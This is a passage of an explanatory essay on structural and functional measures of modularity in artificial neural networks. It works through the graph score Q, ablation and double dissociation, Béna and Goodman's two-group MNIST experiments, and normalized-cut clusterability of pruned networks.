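# Structural and functional measures of modularity in artificial neural networks

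## What a measure of modularity has to specify

A system is modular to the degree that it divides into parts that have many interactions within them and few between them. In a desktop computer, for example, the power supply, disk and screen each connect to the rest through a few cables, and the owner can replace one without changing the others. Engineers design that structure, but artificial neural networks get most of their internal organisation from training, so researchers have to measure whether a network contains modules. Researchers have proposed many scores for this, and the scores often give conflicting results for the same network.

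The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which holds a single number, its activation, that changes with the input. Most networks arrange their neurons in layers. To compute a neuron's activation, the network multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. One common function, the rectifier or ReLU, replaces every negative sum with zero. Suppose a neuron that uses ReLU has two incoming weights, 2 and −0.5. If the two neurons feeding it have activations of 1 and 3, the sum is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and its activation is 0.5. If they have activations of 1 and 5, the sum is −0.5 and its activation is 0. Training sets the weights by adjusting each one many times in small steps to reduce the network's errors on example data, without anyone assigning a role to any particular neuron. The weights stay fixed once training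 ends.

A neural network is also a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Neurons are the nodes, connections are the edges, and the size of a weight gives the strength of an edge. This representation usually leaves out the direction and sign of each connection. Signals run from earlier layers to later ones, but most researchers treat the graph as undirected for simplicity, according to *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019). Researchers usually drop the sign of the weight too, so −3 counts as much as 3. If two neurons always have the same activation and feed a third neuron through weights of 3 and −3, their contributions cancel on every input, but the graph still shows two strong edges.

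### Wiring and jobs

The idea that a module is busy inside and quiet at its border can be read structurally or functionally. In an office, someone could map the phone lines and find that the accounts staff have lines to one another but only one to the warehouse. Or someone could watch the work and find that accounts pays invoices while the warehouse ships boxes. The two maps usually agree, but they can differ. Two teams with almost no lines between them may both pay invoices, and a crowded open-plan room may have a clear division of labour.

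*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) distinguishes structural from functional modularity. A network is structurally modular when connections are much denser inside modules than across them. Functional modularity is the degree to which candidate modules perform specialized and distinct functions, and these candidates need not be the groups that the wiring suggests. A structural measure is therefore a score computed from the weights alone, while a functional measure is computed from what parts of the network do on data or on a task. A module can be any part of a network that someone proposes as a unit.

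"Distinct function" covers several properties. Béna and Goodman take a list of them from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of mental modules. A module should carry out only a sub-function of the whole, respond only to certain kinds of input (domain specificity), and have restricted access to information from outside itself (information encapsulation). Damage to it should leave the other modules working (separate modifiability). A part can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, a group of neurons that responds only to pictures of faces but draws on signals from the entire network would score high on domain specificity and low on encapsulation, and both scores would be correct.

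Neither reading guarantees the other. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, warn that building separate parts into an architecture does not ensure that those parts acquire meaningful roles. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe the converse case, in which a network's functions can be cleanly separated even though individual neurons serve several of them.

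### What people want modularity for

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it, use modularity to support three different claims.

Isolation is the claim that one can study the parts one at a time. A mechanic can learn how a car's brakes work without studying the radio, because the radio doesn't affect the brakes. For a network with billions of weights, this would save a great deal of work. Rossigneux and Haroun describe the interpretability goal of modularity research as decomposing a model into weakly interacting components. Isolation doesn't establish what each component is for, and an isolated component can still be hard to understand.

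To label a part is to claim that it does a job people can name. The fusiform face area, a patch of cortex selectively engaged in face processing, is a famous example from neuroscience. Rossigneux and Haroun report modules in an image classifier that respond to dogs or to vehicles. Such labels can be wrong or incomplete, just as a fuse box switch marked "kitchen" may also feed the hall light, which people may discover only when they turn it off. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in a review of neuroscience methods for interpretability researchers, caution that locating a function by comparing responses, for example to faces and to other objects, yields a correlation and does not prove that the region has a causal role in the task.

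Removal is the claim that one can take out a capability without harming the others. He and colleagues mention the wish to remove "bad capabilities" such as hallucination and bias from models. Success depends on the rest of the network as much as on the part removed. If a second part can provide the same capability, deleting the first won't remove it, even if the first was labeled correctly. If other capabilities depend on the part, deleting it breaks them too.

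### Four choices behind every score

Measures of modularity differ in what a module consists of, what relates two of its elements, how the researcher groups the elements, and what counts as "not modular". Two scores that differ on any of these may measure different things.

Most measures group neurons. Some group weights instead, so two sub-tasks can share a neuron and still count as separate if they use different connections into it. Others use subspaces, which are sets of directions in the space of all possible activations. With two neurons, for example, the sum of the activations might encode one quantity and the difference another. Each neuron then helps encode both, so a measure that assigns whole neurons to sub-tasks shows no separation, even though the two quantities can be read independently from the sum and the difference.

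The relation between elements can be a weight, a correlation or an effect. A weight can be read directly from the network. A correlation measures whether two activations rise and fall together across many inputs, which can happen simply because both follow a common source. Béna and Goodman repeat a remark by the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson that filming a car's speedometer reveals the speed but very little about what moves the car. To measure an effect, the researcher changes one element and records what happens to another, or to the network's output. Effects are the closest match to what isolation and removal require, but they take the most work to measure because each element needs its own experimental run. The result also depends on the size of the change and the inputs used.

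A measure must also specify a partition, which divides all the neurons into non-overlapping groups. There are 115,975 ways to partition ten neurons and about 52 trillion ways to partition twenty. Amer and Maul note that finding the best partition is an NP-complete problem, and in practice researchers rely on approximate searches. Some of these algorithms need the number of groups in advance and return exactly that many, even if the network has no such structure. Rossigneux and Haroun avoid the search. In the simplest version of their method, they divide a layer into equal blocks of adjacent neurons before training, then train the network so that each input uses one block. Saha and colleagues use the tasks to determine the division, adjusting a transformation of the activations until each subspace holds enough information for its own task. They then evaluate the result on held-out data, which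 is necessary because a flexible enough search will find some separation in any sample by chance.

A modularity score can't be interpreted without a baseline. If a partition is scored by the share of connections that fall inside groups, the best possible partition is one big group containing every neuron, as Amer and Maul point out. Even splitting a uniformly connected network into two equal halves keeps about half the connection weight inside the groups, though the network has no modules. The graph score Q therefore subtracts the share expected if the edges were placed at random. Other measures use as baselines copies of the network with shuffled weights, an untrained network, or random groups of the same size. These baselines test different things. A shuffled copy keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement, so it tests whether the arrangement matters, while an untrained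 network tests whether training produced the score. Functional measures need baselines too. As evidence that their modules have semantic content, Rossigneux and Haroun report that classes from the same broad category end up in the same module about three times as often as chance would predict.

### Ablation and double dissociation

The most direct way to measure an effect is ablation, which means switching off part of a network, usually by setting its activations to zero, to see what fails. The reasoning comes from neurologists, who infer what a brain region does from the abilities patients lose when a stroke or injury destroys it. In the textbook case, patients with damage to Broca's area struggle to produce speech but can understand it, and patients with damage to Wernicke's area show the reverse.

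When a lesion disrupts task X and spares task Y, neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation. It does not prove that the tasks depend on different parts of the brain, because, as *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* (Damasceno, 2010) explains, both may rely on the same basic operations, with one demanding more resources. Fatigue, for example, disrupts long division before it disrupts counting. Stronger evidence requires a second lesion, in a different region, that disrupts Y and spares X. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed the name "double dissociation" for this pattern in 1955 and, according to *Double Dissociation* (Caplan, 2018), considered it "needed for conclusive proof" that a function has a location.

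Invented accuracies for a network that reads both digits and letters make the difference visible.

| Part switched off | Network 1, digits | Network 1, letters | Network 2, digits | Network 2, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| A | 55% | 94% | 55% | 94% |
| B | 95% | 58% | 71% | 93% |

Network 1 has a double dissociation. In network 2, both ablations hurt performance on digits and neither hurts performance on letters much, so digits may just be the more fragile task. A researcher who ablated only part A would get identical results for both networks and might call A "the digit module" in each.

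The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of lesion. In Damasceno's example of memory, the left temporal lobe handles verbal material and the right handles material that is hard to put into words, such as faces or abstract designs. To detect that division, the neuropsychologist Marilyn Jones-Gotman asked for tests that require the same kind of memory and differ only in whether the material is verbal. She found that two of the most widely used tests did not qualify. Sub-tasks for a neural network need the same matching, or a difference in difficulty will look like a difference between the network's parts.

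Unlike with patients, researchers can ablate exactly the part of a network they intend, undo the ablation, and try the next part. They still have to choose a replacement for the missing activation, and He and colleagues list the usual options: zero, the average over many inputs, the original value plus random noise, or the value from a different input. If a neuron's activation normally stays around 5, later layers have never encountered a zero there, so using zero can mislead because some of the damage comes from the unfamiliar value. The average removes information about the current input but keeps the usual level. Swapping in the value from another input can show that changing the part is sufficient to change the behaviour, but not that the part is necessary for it. He and colleagues also point to self-repair, in which the rest of a network compensates for an altered part, so an ablation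 that does no harm is weak evidence that the part contributed nothing.

Saha and colleagues call double dissociation the gold standard for establishing modularity in neuroscience, but observe that researchers often settle for a proxy, selectivity, which is how strongly a neuron responds to one function over another. Critics of double dissociation draw some of their best evidence from artificial networks. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examined a network with no separable components that pronounced written words by way of their meaning. Damage to it still produced a double dissociation between reading concrete words and reading abstract ones. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and attributes them to the tails of a bell curve, since among many random lesions a few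 will happen to hurt one task most and a few the other. Some modellers reply that fully distributed networks do not produce valid double dissociations. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* reports a more basic objection, a classical view that the method is valid only if one already assumes modularity. If so, a double dissociation cannot by itself establish modularity.

I would not throw the method out over this.

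A lesion study on an artificial network can use hundreds of random ablations of the same size as a control, which brain research can rarely do. If a double dissociation is far stronger than any these ablations produce, it is hard to explain as an extreme result of random damage.

### How a graph score became the default

The usual starting point for measuring modularity in networks is still a graph score, largely because of work on evolved networks, which researchers produce by mutation and selection instead of by gradually adjusting weights. Amer and Maul summarise the two best-known studies. In 2005 Kashtan and Alon proposed that networks become modular when they evolve under changing goals that share sub-goals. In 2013 Clune, Mouret and Lipson proposed that selection for less wiring first produces modularity and changing goals help to maintain it. Both groups needed a single number to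 follow over many generations, and both used a version of Q. Q suited their small networks with few connections, where it is natural to count edges. A typical trained network has every possible connection between neighbouring layers, with weights of all sizes, so its Q depends on how the researcher turns those weights into edges.

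## The graph score Q, and a network built to test it

Newman and Girvan proposed Q in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* (2004) because they needed an objective way to choose how many communities to divide a network into.

### Q term by term

Take six nodes that form two triangles, with one extra edge running from a corner of one triangle to a corner of the other. The network has seven edges, and the obvious partition makes each triangle a group. For any partition, the score is

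Q = sum over groups of [ e/m − (d/2m)² ]

where m is the number of edges in the whole network, e is the number of edges inside the group, and d is the group's total degree. A node's degree is the number of edges that end at it.

The term e/m is the share of all edges that lie inside the group, here 3/7 for each triangle. The term (d/2m)² is the share expected by chance. Cutting every edge in the middle would leave 14 loose ends. The nodes of each triangle have degrees 2, 2 and 3, so each triangle has 7 of these ends. If the ends were rejoined at random, a new edge would have both ends in a given triangle with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Q is therefore 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Putting all six nodes into one group gives 1 − 1 = 0, and giving every node its own group gives −0.17.

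In *Modularity and community structure in networks* (2006), Newman writes the same quantity pair by pair. For each pair of nodes in the same group, he takes the number of edges between them and subtracts the number expected by chance, which is the product of their degrees divided by 2m. The two nodes at the ends of the bridge have degree 3, so the expected number of edges between them is 9/14, or 0.64. The other two corners of a triangle have degree 2, so the expected number is only 0.29. Within a group, an edge between two sparsely connected nodes therefore adds more to Q than an edge between two highly connected ones. Newman tested the measure on the friendships in a karate club that later split in two after a dispute. An approximate search for the partition with the highest Q matched the real split exactly.

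In a neural network, m, e and d become sums of weight sizes instead of counts. If the triangle edges above weigh 1 and the bridge weighs 3, Q falls to 0.17. If the bridge weighs 0.2, Q rises to 0.47. Some researchers apply the formula to similarities between neurons' activations, in which case Q is no longer a structural measure. The maximum Q for g groups is 1 − 1/g, reached when the groups are equal and have no connections between them, so a division into two groups can never exceed 0.5.

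### High scores without modules

Researchers usually don't know the partition in advance, so they report the highest Q that a search can find. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (2004), worked out what such a search finds in a random network. In their example, each pair among 200 nodes has a 2% chance of a link, which gives about 400 links. If the nodes are divided into seven groups at random, each group contains about eight links. But there are so many possible divisions that some happen to match where the links fell by chance, and the best ones typically have about 36 links in each group, for a Q of about 0.49. This is above the level of 0.3 to 0.4 that Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection* (2007), say usually indicates real modules.

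Guimerà and colleagues find that the highest Q of a large random graph falls as the graph gets denser. It is roughly inversely proportional to the two-thirds power of the average number of links per node, so a graph with eight times as many links per node has about a quarter of the Q. Deleting weights from a neural network, even at random, will therefore tend to raise the Q that a search can find.

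Layers inflate Q too. Suppose a network has ten layers of equal width, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and all the weights are equal. This network has no modules in the ordinary sense. If layers 1 to 3 form one group, layers 4 to 7 another and layers 8 to 10 a third, seven of the nine blocks of connections lie inside a group. They hold 78% of the weight, while the chance expectation is 35%, so Q is 0.43. Q is high because the chance term allows an edge between any two nodes, while a layered network permits edges only between neighbouring layers. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, point out that the assumption that any node can connect to any other is rarely accurate for real networks in general.

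Biologists who study how modularity evolves deal with part of this by normalizing. Kashtan and Alon, for instance, computed

Qm = (Q − Qrand) / (Qmax − Qrand)

where Qrand is the average for random networks of the same make-up and Qmax is the highest value such a network could reach. A network with Q = 0.55, in a setting where random networks average 0.45 and the maximum is 0.65, would get 0.5. The correction matters a great deal for the hypothesis that evolution produces modularity by selecting for less wiring. As *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018) explains, locally dense sets of nodes turn up more easily in sparse random networks than in dense ones, so raw Q would rise as wiring became sparser even if selection had done nothing else. That paper also separates two uses of Q that others often run together. One is the score of the best partition a search can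 find. The other is the score of a partition that some hypothesis predicted beforehand, and a lucky search can't inflate that one.

In *Modular co-evolution of metabolic networks*, the human metabolic network has a Q of 0.8868, but most of that score comes from the network's size and degrees. Fifty rewired copies that kept each node's degree had an average Q of 0.7804, with a standard deviation of 0.0056. The real network's score is 19 standard deviations above that average, so the difference is not due to chance, but it is only 0.11.

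Normalization is reliable only if the random networks are a suitable baseline. If a researcher rewires the ten-layer network above by moving edges anywhere, the copies lose their layers, and the original looks more modular than the baseline just because it has layers. Shuffling the weights only within each layer avoids this.

### Small groups merge, and many partitions tie

Even when a network has real modules, the partition with the highest Q may not identify them. Fortunato and Barthélemy describe a ring of 30 cliques, where a clique is a set of nodes that all connect to each other. Each clique has five nodes, and a single link joins it to the next. The cliques are the obvious modules, but the partition into 30 cliques scores 0.876, while the partition that pairs neighbouring cliques scores 0.888.

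Merging two neighbouring cliques raises Q because they share more links than chance predicts. Each clique has a total degree of 22, and the network has 330 links, so chance predicts 22 × 22 / 660 = 0.73 links between any two cliques, fewer than the one link that joins neighbours. In a ring of fewer than 22 such cliques, chance predicts more than one link and the cliques stay separate. Whether Q identifies a clique as a module therefore depends on how many other cliques are in the network. Fortunato and Barthélemy found that groups with very few links between them risk being merged if they have fewer than about √(L/2) internal links, where L is the number of links in the whole network. With a million links, maximizing Q could merge a fully connected group of 38 nodes with a neighbour.

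Multiplying the chance term by an adjustable factor lets researchers look for smaller or larger groups. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, found that this repair does not work when groups differ in size, because a low factor merges small groups and a high one splits large groups. In their test networks, no setting recovered the true groups, even where other methods found them easily.

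Merging may be less of a problem in trained neural networks than in the ring. Good and colleagues used the same cliques but spread each one's outside weight evenly over all the others instead of just two neighbours. Merging cliques then never raises Q, however large the network gets. A dense network with many small weights between groups is closer to this case than to the ring.

But density makes another problem worse, which is that many different partitions score almost as high as the best one. With twenty roughly equal groups, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 0.005. Merging twenty connected groups can produce at least 524,288 partitions, and as many as 52 trillion if every group connects to every other, as in dense networks. Good and colleagues sampled high-scoring partitions of real metabolic networks, including one of 482 nodes from the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*, and found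 that they differed in the composition of the largest groups, not just in small leftovers. For interpretability this is Q's most damaging fault, because someone who runs a search, finds a large group and names it may get a different large group from the next run at practically the same score.

Scores from different networks are also hard to compare, because the maximum Q tends to grow with a network's size and number of modules. Good and colleagues cite an estimate of at least 0.984 for a graph of 118 million web pages. They advise against comparing raw values across networks, for example by plotting Q against size.

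### Two groups and one bit

These problems mostly come from searching for a partition or from comparing networks of different sizes and densities. Béna and Goodman built a network that avoids both, then tested whether Q predicts what the groups do. They first posted the work in 2021 as *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*.

The network has two groups of 100 neurons. It is recurrent, so neurons also receive activations from the previous time step, and the groups can exchange signals while they work. Every neuron connects to every other neuron in its group. Between the groups, only a fraction p of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction exists, and Béna and Goodman set p. Because the groups are built into the network, the partition is known without a search.

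Each group sees one image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network has to return one of the two digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if they differ. (The paper's formula and verbal description disagree about which case goes with which digit, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Each group can recognise its own digit and needs only one bit of information from the other group, which is whether the other digit is odd or even. If structure leads to function anywhere, it should do so here, because the task and the network both split into two halves, and each half of the network sees only its own half of the input.

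Q follows from p in a few lines. Let n be the number of neurons in a group. The two groups contain n² connections each, 2n² in all, and 2pn² more run between them, pn² in each direction. The share inside the groups is 2n² / (2n² + 2pn²) = 1/(1 + p). By chance, since each group sends half of all the connections and receives half, a quarter would start and end in the first group and a quarter in the second, which makes one half. So

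Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

With every cross-connection present, p = 1 and Q = 0. With none, Q = 0.5, the ceiling for two groups.

### Three measures of what each group does

Béna and Goodman measured function in three ways, each on the trained network with its weights frozen.

The readout measure tests what information a group holds. They passed one group's activations through a narrow bottleneck layer and retrained only the readout, the final part that produces an answer, to identify one of the two digits. The first group is specialized if the readout can identify the first digit from that group's activations but not the second.

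A second measure uses a weight mask for each digit, trained to keep only the 5% of weights most useful for identifying that digit. If the two groups are specialized, each mask should keep weights mainly in the group that handles its digit.

The correlation measure needs no retraining. It correlates the group's activations (its hidden state) across pairs of inputs that share one digit but differ in the other. If the activations stay similar whenever the first digit is the same, whatever the second digit is, the group mostly represents the first digit.

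Each measure gives a score for every combination of group and digit. A specialization ratio then compares a group's score on one digit with its score on the other. This comparison is needed because a group can score high without being specialized, as when a readout can identify both digits perfectly from that group.

All three measures rise with Q, but they rise very late.

| Q | Cross-connections present each way (of 10,000) | Readout and correlation measures | Weight-mask measure |
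|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | about 100 | Specialization appears only above this point | Substantial |
| 0.40 | about 1,110 | Little or none | Starts to rise substantially |
| 0.35 | about 1,765 | Little or none | Little or none |

In this experiment, the three measures detected no division of labor between the network's two groups, although its Q was 0.35 out of a maximum of 0.5, which is clearly modular by the usual rule of thumb.

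The reason is that Q measures the share of connections that run between groups, not how much information they can carry. Naming one of ten digits takes about 3.3 bits. At Q = 0.49, the 100 cross-connections carry 100 numbers at every time step, so each group can still send the other its complete answer many times over, and training does nothing to discourage this. Q also changes very little at this end of its scale. Going from 100 cross-connections to one raises Q only from 0.490 to 0.4999, yet most of the change in behaviour happens in that range.

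It is less clear why the mask measure rises earlier than the others, but the 5% limit is a likely explanation. A mask that can keep only a few weights will tend to use the shortest route to the answer, which runs through the group that receives the digit, even if the other group also holds a good copy of it. The readout measure would detect that copy. If so, the two measures disagree because the mask measure shows where the task can be done with few weights, while the readout measure shows where the information is.

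### What the 2025 version changed

A much revised version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, appeared in *Nature Communications* in January 2025. Béna and Goodman cut the groups from 100 neurons to 25, so that the network could solve the task but had little spare capacity. They also replaced the weight masks with an ablation measure, in which they trained one readout to name the digits from both groups together, then switched off one group and recorded which digit the readout identified less accurately.

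The new version also changes the scoring. A readout with no information about a digit is still right 10% of the time, so a ratio of raw accuracies can never show complete specialization. The new score subtracts the chance level and rescales, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1. For example, if a readout on the first group identifies the first digit with 95% accuracy and the second with 28%, the rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.20, and the group's specialization is the difference, 0.74. The network's specialization is half the difference between its two groups' specializations. It is 0.74 if the second group scores −0.74, and 0 if both groups favour the same digit equally.

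A network scores 1 on the ablation measure only if it shows a complete double dissociation. The sub-tasks are well matched, since both are digit recognition. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret, because a network gets 0.5 if one group is fully specialized and the other not at all, or if both groups are half specialized.

The main result still held. Above Q = 0.4, the smaller networks showed only weak specialization, and all three measures rose sharply as Q approached its maximum. Béna and Goodman take the agreement between the measures as a sign that functional modularity may be a meaningful concept despite its contested definitions. That is reasonable, although the three measures no longer included the masks, the one measure that had behaved differently in 2021.

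They then varied almost everything else in the set-up to find out when specialization does appear. Correlated inputs prevented it, because when the two digits were often the same, each group's own digit carried much information about the other's. Specialization was stronger when the groups received different kinds of input, such as letters from separate sets.

Scarce connections or neurons encouraged the groups to specialize. In networks whose groups had separate inputs, the main factor was the number of connections between groups. In networks whose groups both saw both digits, it was the number of neurons, and specialization began around the size at which one group could no longer handle two digits alone.

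The first of these findings shows that no threshold on Q can apply to networks of all sizes. Q depends on the fraction p, while specialization depended mainly on the number of cross-connections, pn². A Q of 0.49 allows about 6 cross-connections each way between groups of 25 neurons, about 100 between groups of 100, and about 10,000 between groups of 1,000. If specialization depends on this number, a large network with Q = 0.49 can mix its functions far more than a small one with the same score.

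How the network produced its answer also affected the functional measures. In some versions each group had its own output, and the network used the answer of the more confident group. Often one group ended up making all the decisions and so needed information about both digits, while the other gave it context. These networks scored as less specialized. Béna and Goodman concede that deciding and advising could count as a division of labour in its own right, which their measures, built around the two digits, do not detect.

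The timing results are the most novel part of the revision. Béna and Goodman computed specialization at each time step in networks with separate inputs and a shared output. When the groups had many cross-connections, specialization dropped as they began to communicate, then stayed level. It kept falling when the images contained fresh noise at every step, which gave the groups new information to share. When the digits appeared at random times, specialization followed the input, and if only one digit was visible, both groups began to specialize on it. A single score for a whole network averages over these changes, and the same network can look specialized or not depending on when it is measured.

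Béna and Goodman acknowledge that they used Q because it is the standard score and did not systematically try alternatives, so part of the mismatch may come from Q rather than from structural modularity in general. They also note that they measured only the two groups they had built, so they could have missed specialized parts that cut across both, and that the networks were small and the tasks simple. Still, the experiment's conditions favored a link between structure and function, and a Q of 0.4 did not guarantee specialization. A similar Q in a large network, where a search finds the partition, is even weaker evidence of specialization.

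### Q on trained networks in 2026

Researchers still report Q for trained networks, mostly in work that connects machine learning with neuroscience. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) trained eleven kinds of recurrent network on three decision-making tasks, and gave some of them starting weights, neuron positions and wiring constraints taken from measurements of mouse visual cortex. Several of the constrained networks developed a Q of about 0.4 to 0.5, while networks without some of these features stayed near 0.1. Shakiba and colleagues describe the high values as "indicating the emergence of distinct functional subnetworks", but Béna and Goodman's results call this inference from structure to function into question. A higher Q also did not always accompany better performance, since one variant with a distinctly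 lower Q had higher mean accuracy on all three tasks than a closely related variant in the 0.4 to 0.5 range.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a signed form of the score in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*. They train networks under Dale's principle, the rule that a biological neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. On a benchmark of 20 cognitive tasks, these networks had higher signed modularity than ordinary recurrent networks, whichever of two clustering methods was used to find the groups.

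The sign matters because, in a task that required choosing the stronger of two noisy signals, the neurons formed two groups, with mostly positive weights inside each group and mostly negative weights between them. Ordinary Q ignores sign, so strong inhibition between the groups would count as a strong tie and lower the score. A signed score can treat the same inhibition as a boundary, which suits a network in which two groups compete. But groups that strongly inhibit each other affect each other on every choice, so a high signed score doesn't guarantee that one group could be studied or removed without disturbing the other.

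## Clustering a network by its weights with the normalized cut

Newman and Girvan devised Q for networks of every kind, and its chance term ignores the layers of a neural network. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper, Hod and colleagues replaced Q with the normalized cut, or n-cut, and the chance term with shuffled copies of the network. They turned a trained network's weights into a graph, divided the graph into 12 groups with spectral clustering, and calculated the n-cut of the division. They then did the same with 50 shuffled copies. An earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used 4 groups and 320 copies. Both papers cover image classifiers that are small and old by the standards of 2026, but later researchers have adapted the method, including for language models.

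### The score

The graph uses absolute weights as edge strengths and includes the input pixels and the outputs as nodes. Many of the networks went through pruning, which deletes most of the weights late in training, and any neuron that loses all its weights drops out of the graph. For a given partition,

n-cut = sum over groups of [ cut / vol ]

where vol is the group's total degree and cut is the total strength of the edges that run from the group to the rest of the network.

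Each term, cut/vol, is the probability of landing outside the group if we pick one of the group's connection ends at random, with probability proportional to weight, and follow the connection to its other end. In the two triangles joined by a bridge, each triangle has seven connection ends, one of which belongs to the bridge, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or 0.29. It rises to 0.67 if the bridge has weight 3 and falls to 0.06 if the bridge has weight 0.2.

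With k groups, the n-cut ranges from 0 to k, and a random division of an evenly connected graph scores about k − 1, or about 11 for twelve groups. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average chance of leaving a group, which is easier to interpret.

For groups of equal total degree, n-cut and Q are the same measure on different scales, because Q = 1 − (n-cut + 1)/k. When the groups' total degrees differ, Q weights each group by its share of the network, while n-cut weights all groups equally, whether they have five neurons or five hundred.

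### How the algorithm picks the groups

Spectral clustering gives each neuron a few coordinates, chosen so that strongly connected neurons end up close together, and then groups neurons whose coordinates are close. The coordinates come from eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian matrix, D⁻¹(D − A), where A is the table of edge strengths and D holds each neuron's degree on its diagonal. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per neuron, that the matrix only scales by a constant, the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is small, neurons joined by strong edges have similar numbers.

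The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, and its eigenvector gives every neuron the same number. For the two triangles, the next eigenvalue is 0.20. Its eigenvector gives the corners of one triangle the numbers 1, 1 and 0.59, and the corners of the other −1, −1 and −0.59, so the signs separate the two triangles. To find k groups, the algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which gives each neuron k coordinates. A standard method, k-means, then sorts the neurons into k groups around k centres. The result approximates the partition with the lowest n-cut.

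### Why the baseline is a shuffled copy

Layered structure lowers the n-cut, just as it raises Q. In the network of ten equal, uniformly connected layers, the partition into layers 1 to 3, 4 to 7 and 8 to 10 has an n-cut of 0.65, compared with about 2 for three random groups.

Filan and colleagues therefore make 50 copies of the trained network and shuffle the weights within each layer, which also keeps the number of zeros the same. They run the same clustering search on each copy so that the comparison doesn't favor the trained network. The probability that the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 copies by chance is 1 in 51, just under 2%.

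This gives two scores. Absolute clusterability measures how low the n-cut is, and relative clusterability measures how it compares with the n-cuts of the shuffled copies. A network can score well on one and badly on the other.

Shuffling does not preserve each neuron's degree, whereas the rewiring in the metabolic study did. A trained network usually has some neurons with far more weight than others, and shuffling evens out these differences. A difference between the network and its shuffled copies may therefore come partly from a few dominant neurons rather than from groups.

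### What trained networks score

The main experiments use networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and 90% of their weights pruned. The researchers trained some of them with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. These are the results for MNIST with 12 groups.

| Pruned networks | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Average chance of leaving a group | Same, shuffled copies |
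|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without dropout | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| With dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 69.6% | 77.1% |

Training groups the weights more than chance would, but the effect is small. Even in the networks trained with dropout, about seven in ten connections drawn at random lead out of their group. If the 12 groups had equal total degrees, these n-cuts would correspond to a Q of 0.18 without dropout and 0.22 with it, both below the usual threshold for real modules. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes its networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

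The 2020 paper also measured 200 untrained networks as a baseline. With four groups, they all scored between 2.3 and 2.45. Pruned MNIST networks trained without dropout averaged 2.00, and their shuffled copies averaged 2.04. So roughly nine-tenths of the drop from the untrained scores came from changes in the number and sizes of the weights, and the rest came from how training arranged them. With dropout, the average was 1.84, and the arrangement accounted for more than a third of the drop.

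The dropout result surprised the researchers. Dropout discourages a neuron from relying on a few others, so they had expected dropout to spread connections out and make networks less clusterable.

A reviewer in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, was less impressed by the pruning results, because deleting weights seems to make a network more clusterable almost by definition. One of the researchers replied that expander graphs have few edges yet hardly cluster, though he conceded that their wiring doesn't fit a neural network. The comparison with shuffled copies answers the objection better, since the copies are equally sparse but less clusterable.

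The 2020 paper also tested networks in which only the weights that survived pruning were shuffled, which kept the same connections deleted. In the examples shown, these networks had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled ones but higher n-cuts than the trained networks. So both which connections survive and how large their weights are contribute to the clustering.

When divided into two groups instead of 12, the trained networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies, possibly because the two-way split with the lowest normalized cut separates early layers from late ones, and shuffling weights within layers hardly changes the value of that cut. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, five of the ten networks trained without dropout in 2020 were less clusterable than all 320 of their copies.

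Results for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, were also mixed, with a weak or absent effect in the small ones. Among larger models trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, ResNet-50 had one of the highest clusterability scores in the 2021 paper. But the clustering algorithm was less stable on these models, and Rohin Shah, who edits the Alignment Newsletter, pointed out that there are more chances to find a good cut in a bigger network. Shah also asked what would happen with hundreds or thousands of groups, since 12 is very few for a large model.

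### Fragments that break off

Pruning sometimes cuts a few neurons off from the rest of the network. No connections lead out of such a fragment, so if it forms one of the groups, its term in the n-cut is 0. In a network where the average term is about 0.77, one isolated pair of neurons lowers the n-cut by at least that much, which is more than twice the gap between the MNIST networks without dropout and their shuffled copies. Several fragments can bring the n-cut close to 0 while the main body of the network is no more modular than before. Filan and colleagues found networks with this problem and retrained them.

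The same fault can affect the baseline. L1 regularization penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them towards zero. Networks trained with it and then pruned had an n-cut of 10.1, while their shuffled copies had an n-cut of 2.7, so they look extremely unmodular by relative clusterability.

More likely, training had concentrated the few remaining weights in a connected core, and shuffling scattered them across the whole layer, leaving many in isolated fragments. If so, the 2.7 measures how easily a very sparse random network splits into disconnected pieces. Comparing n-cuts therefore requires checking how many connected pieces the trained network and its shuffled copies have.

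### Clusters without meaningful sub-tasks

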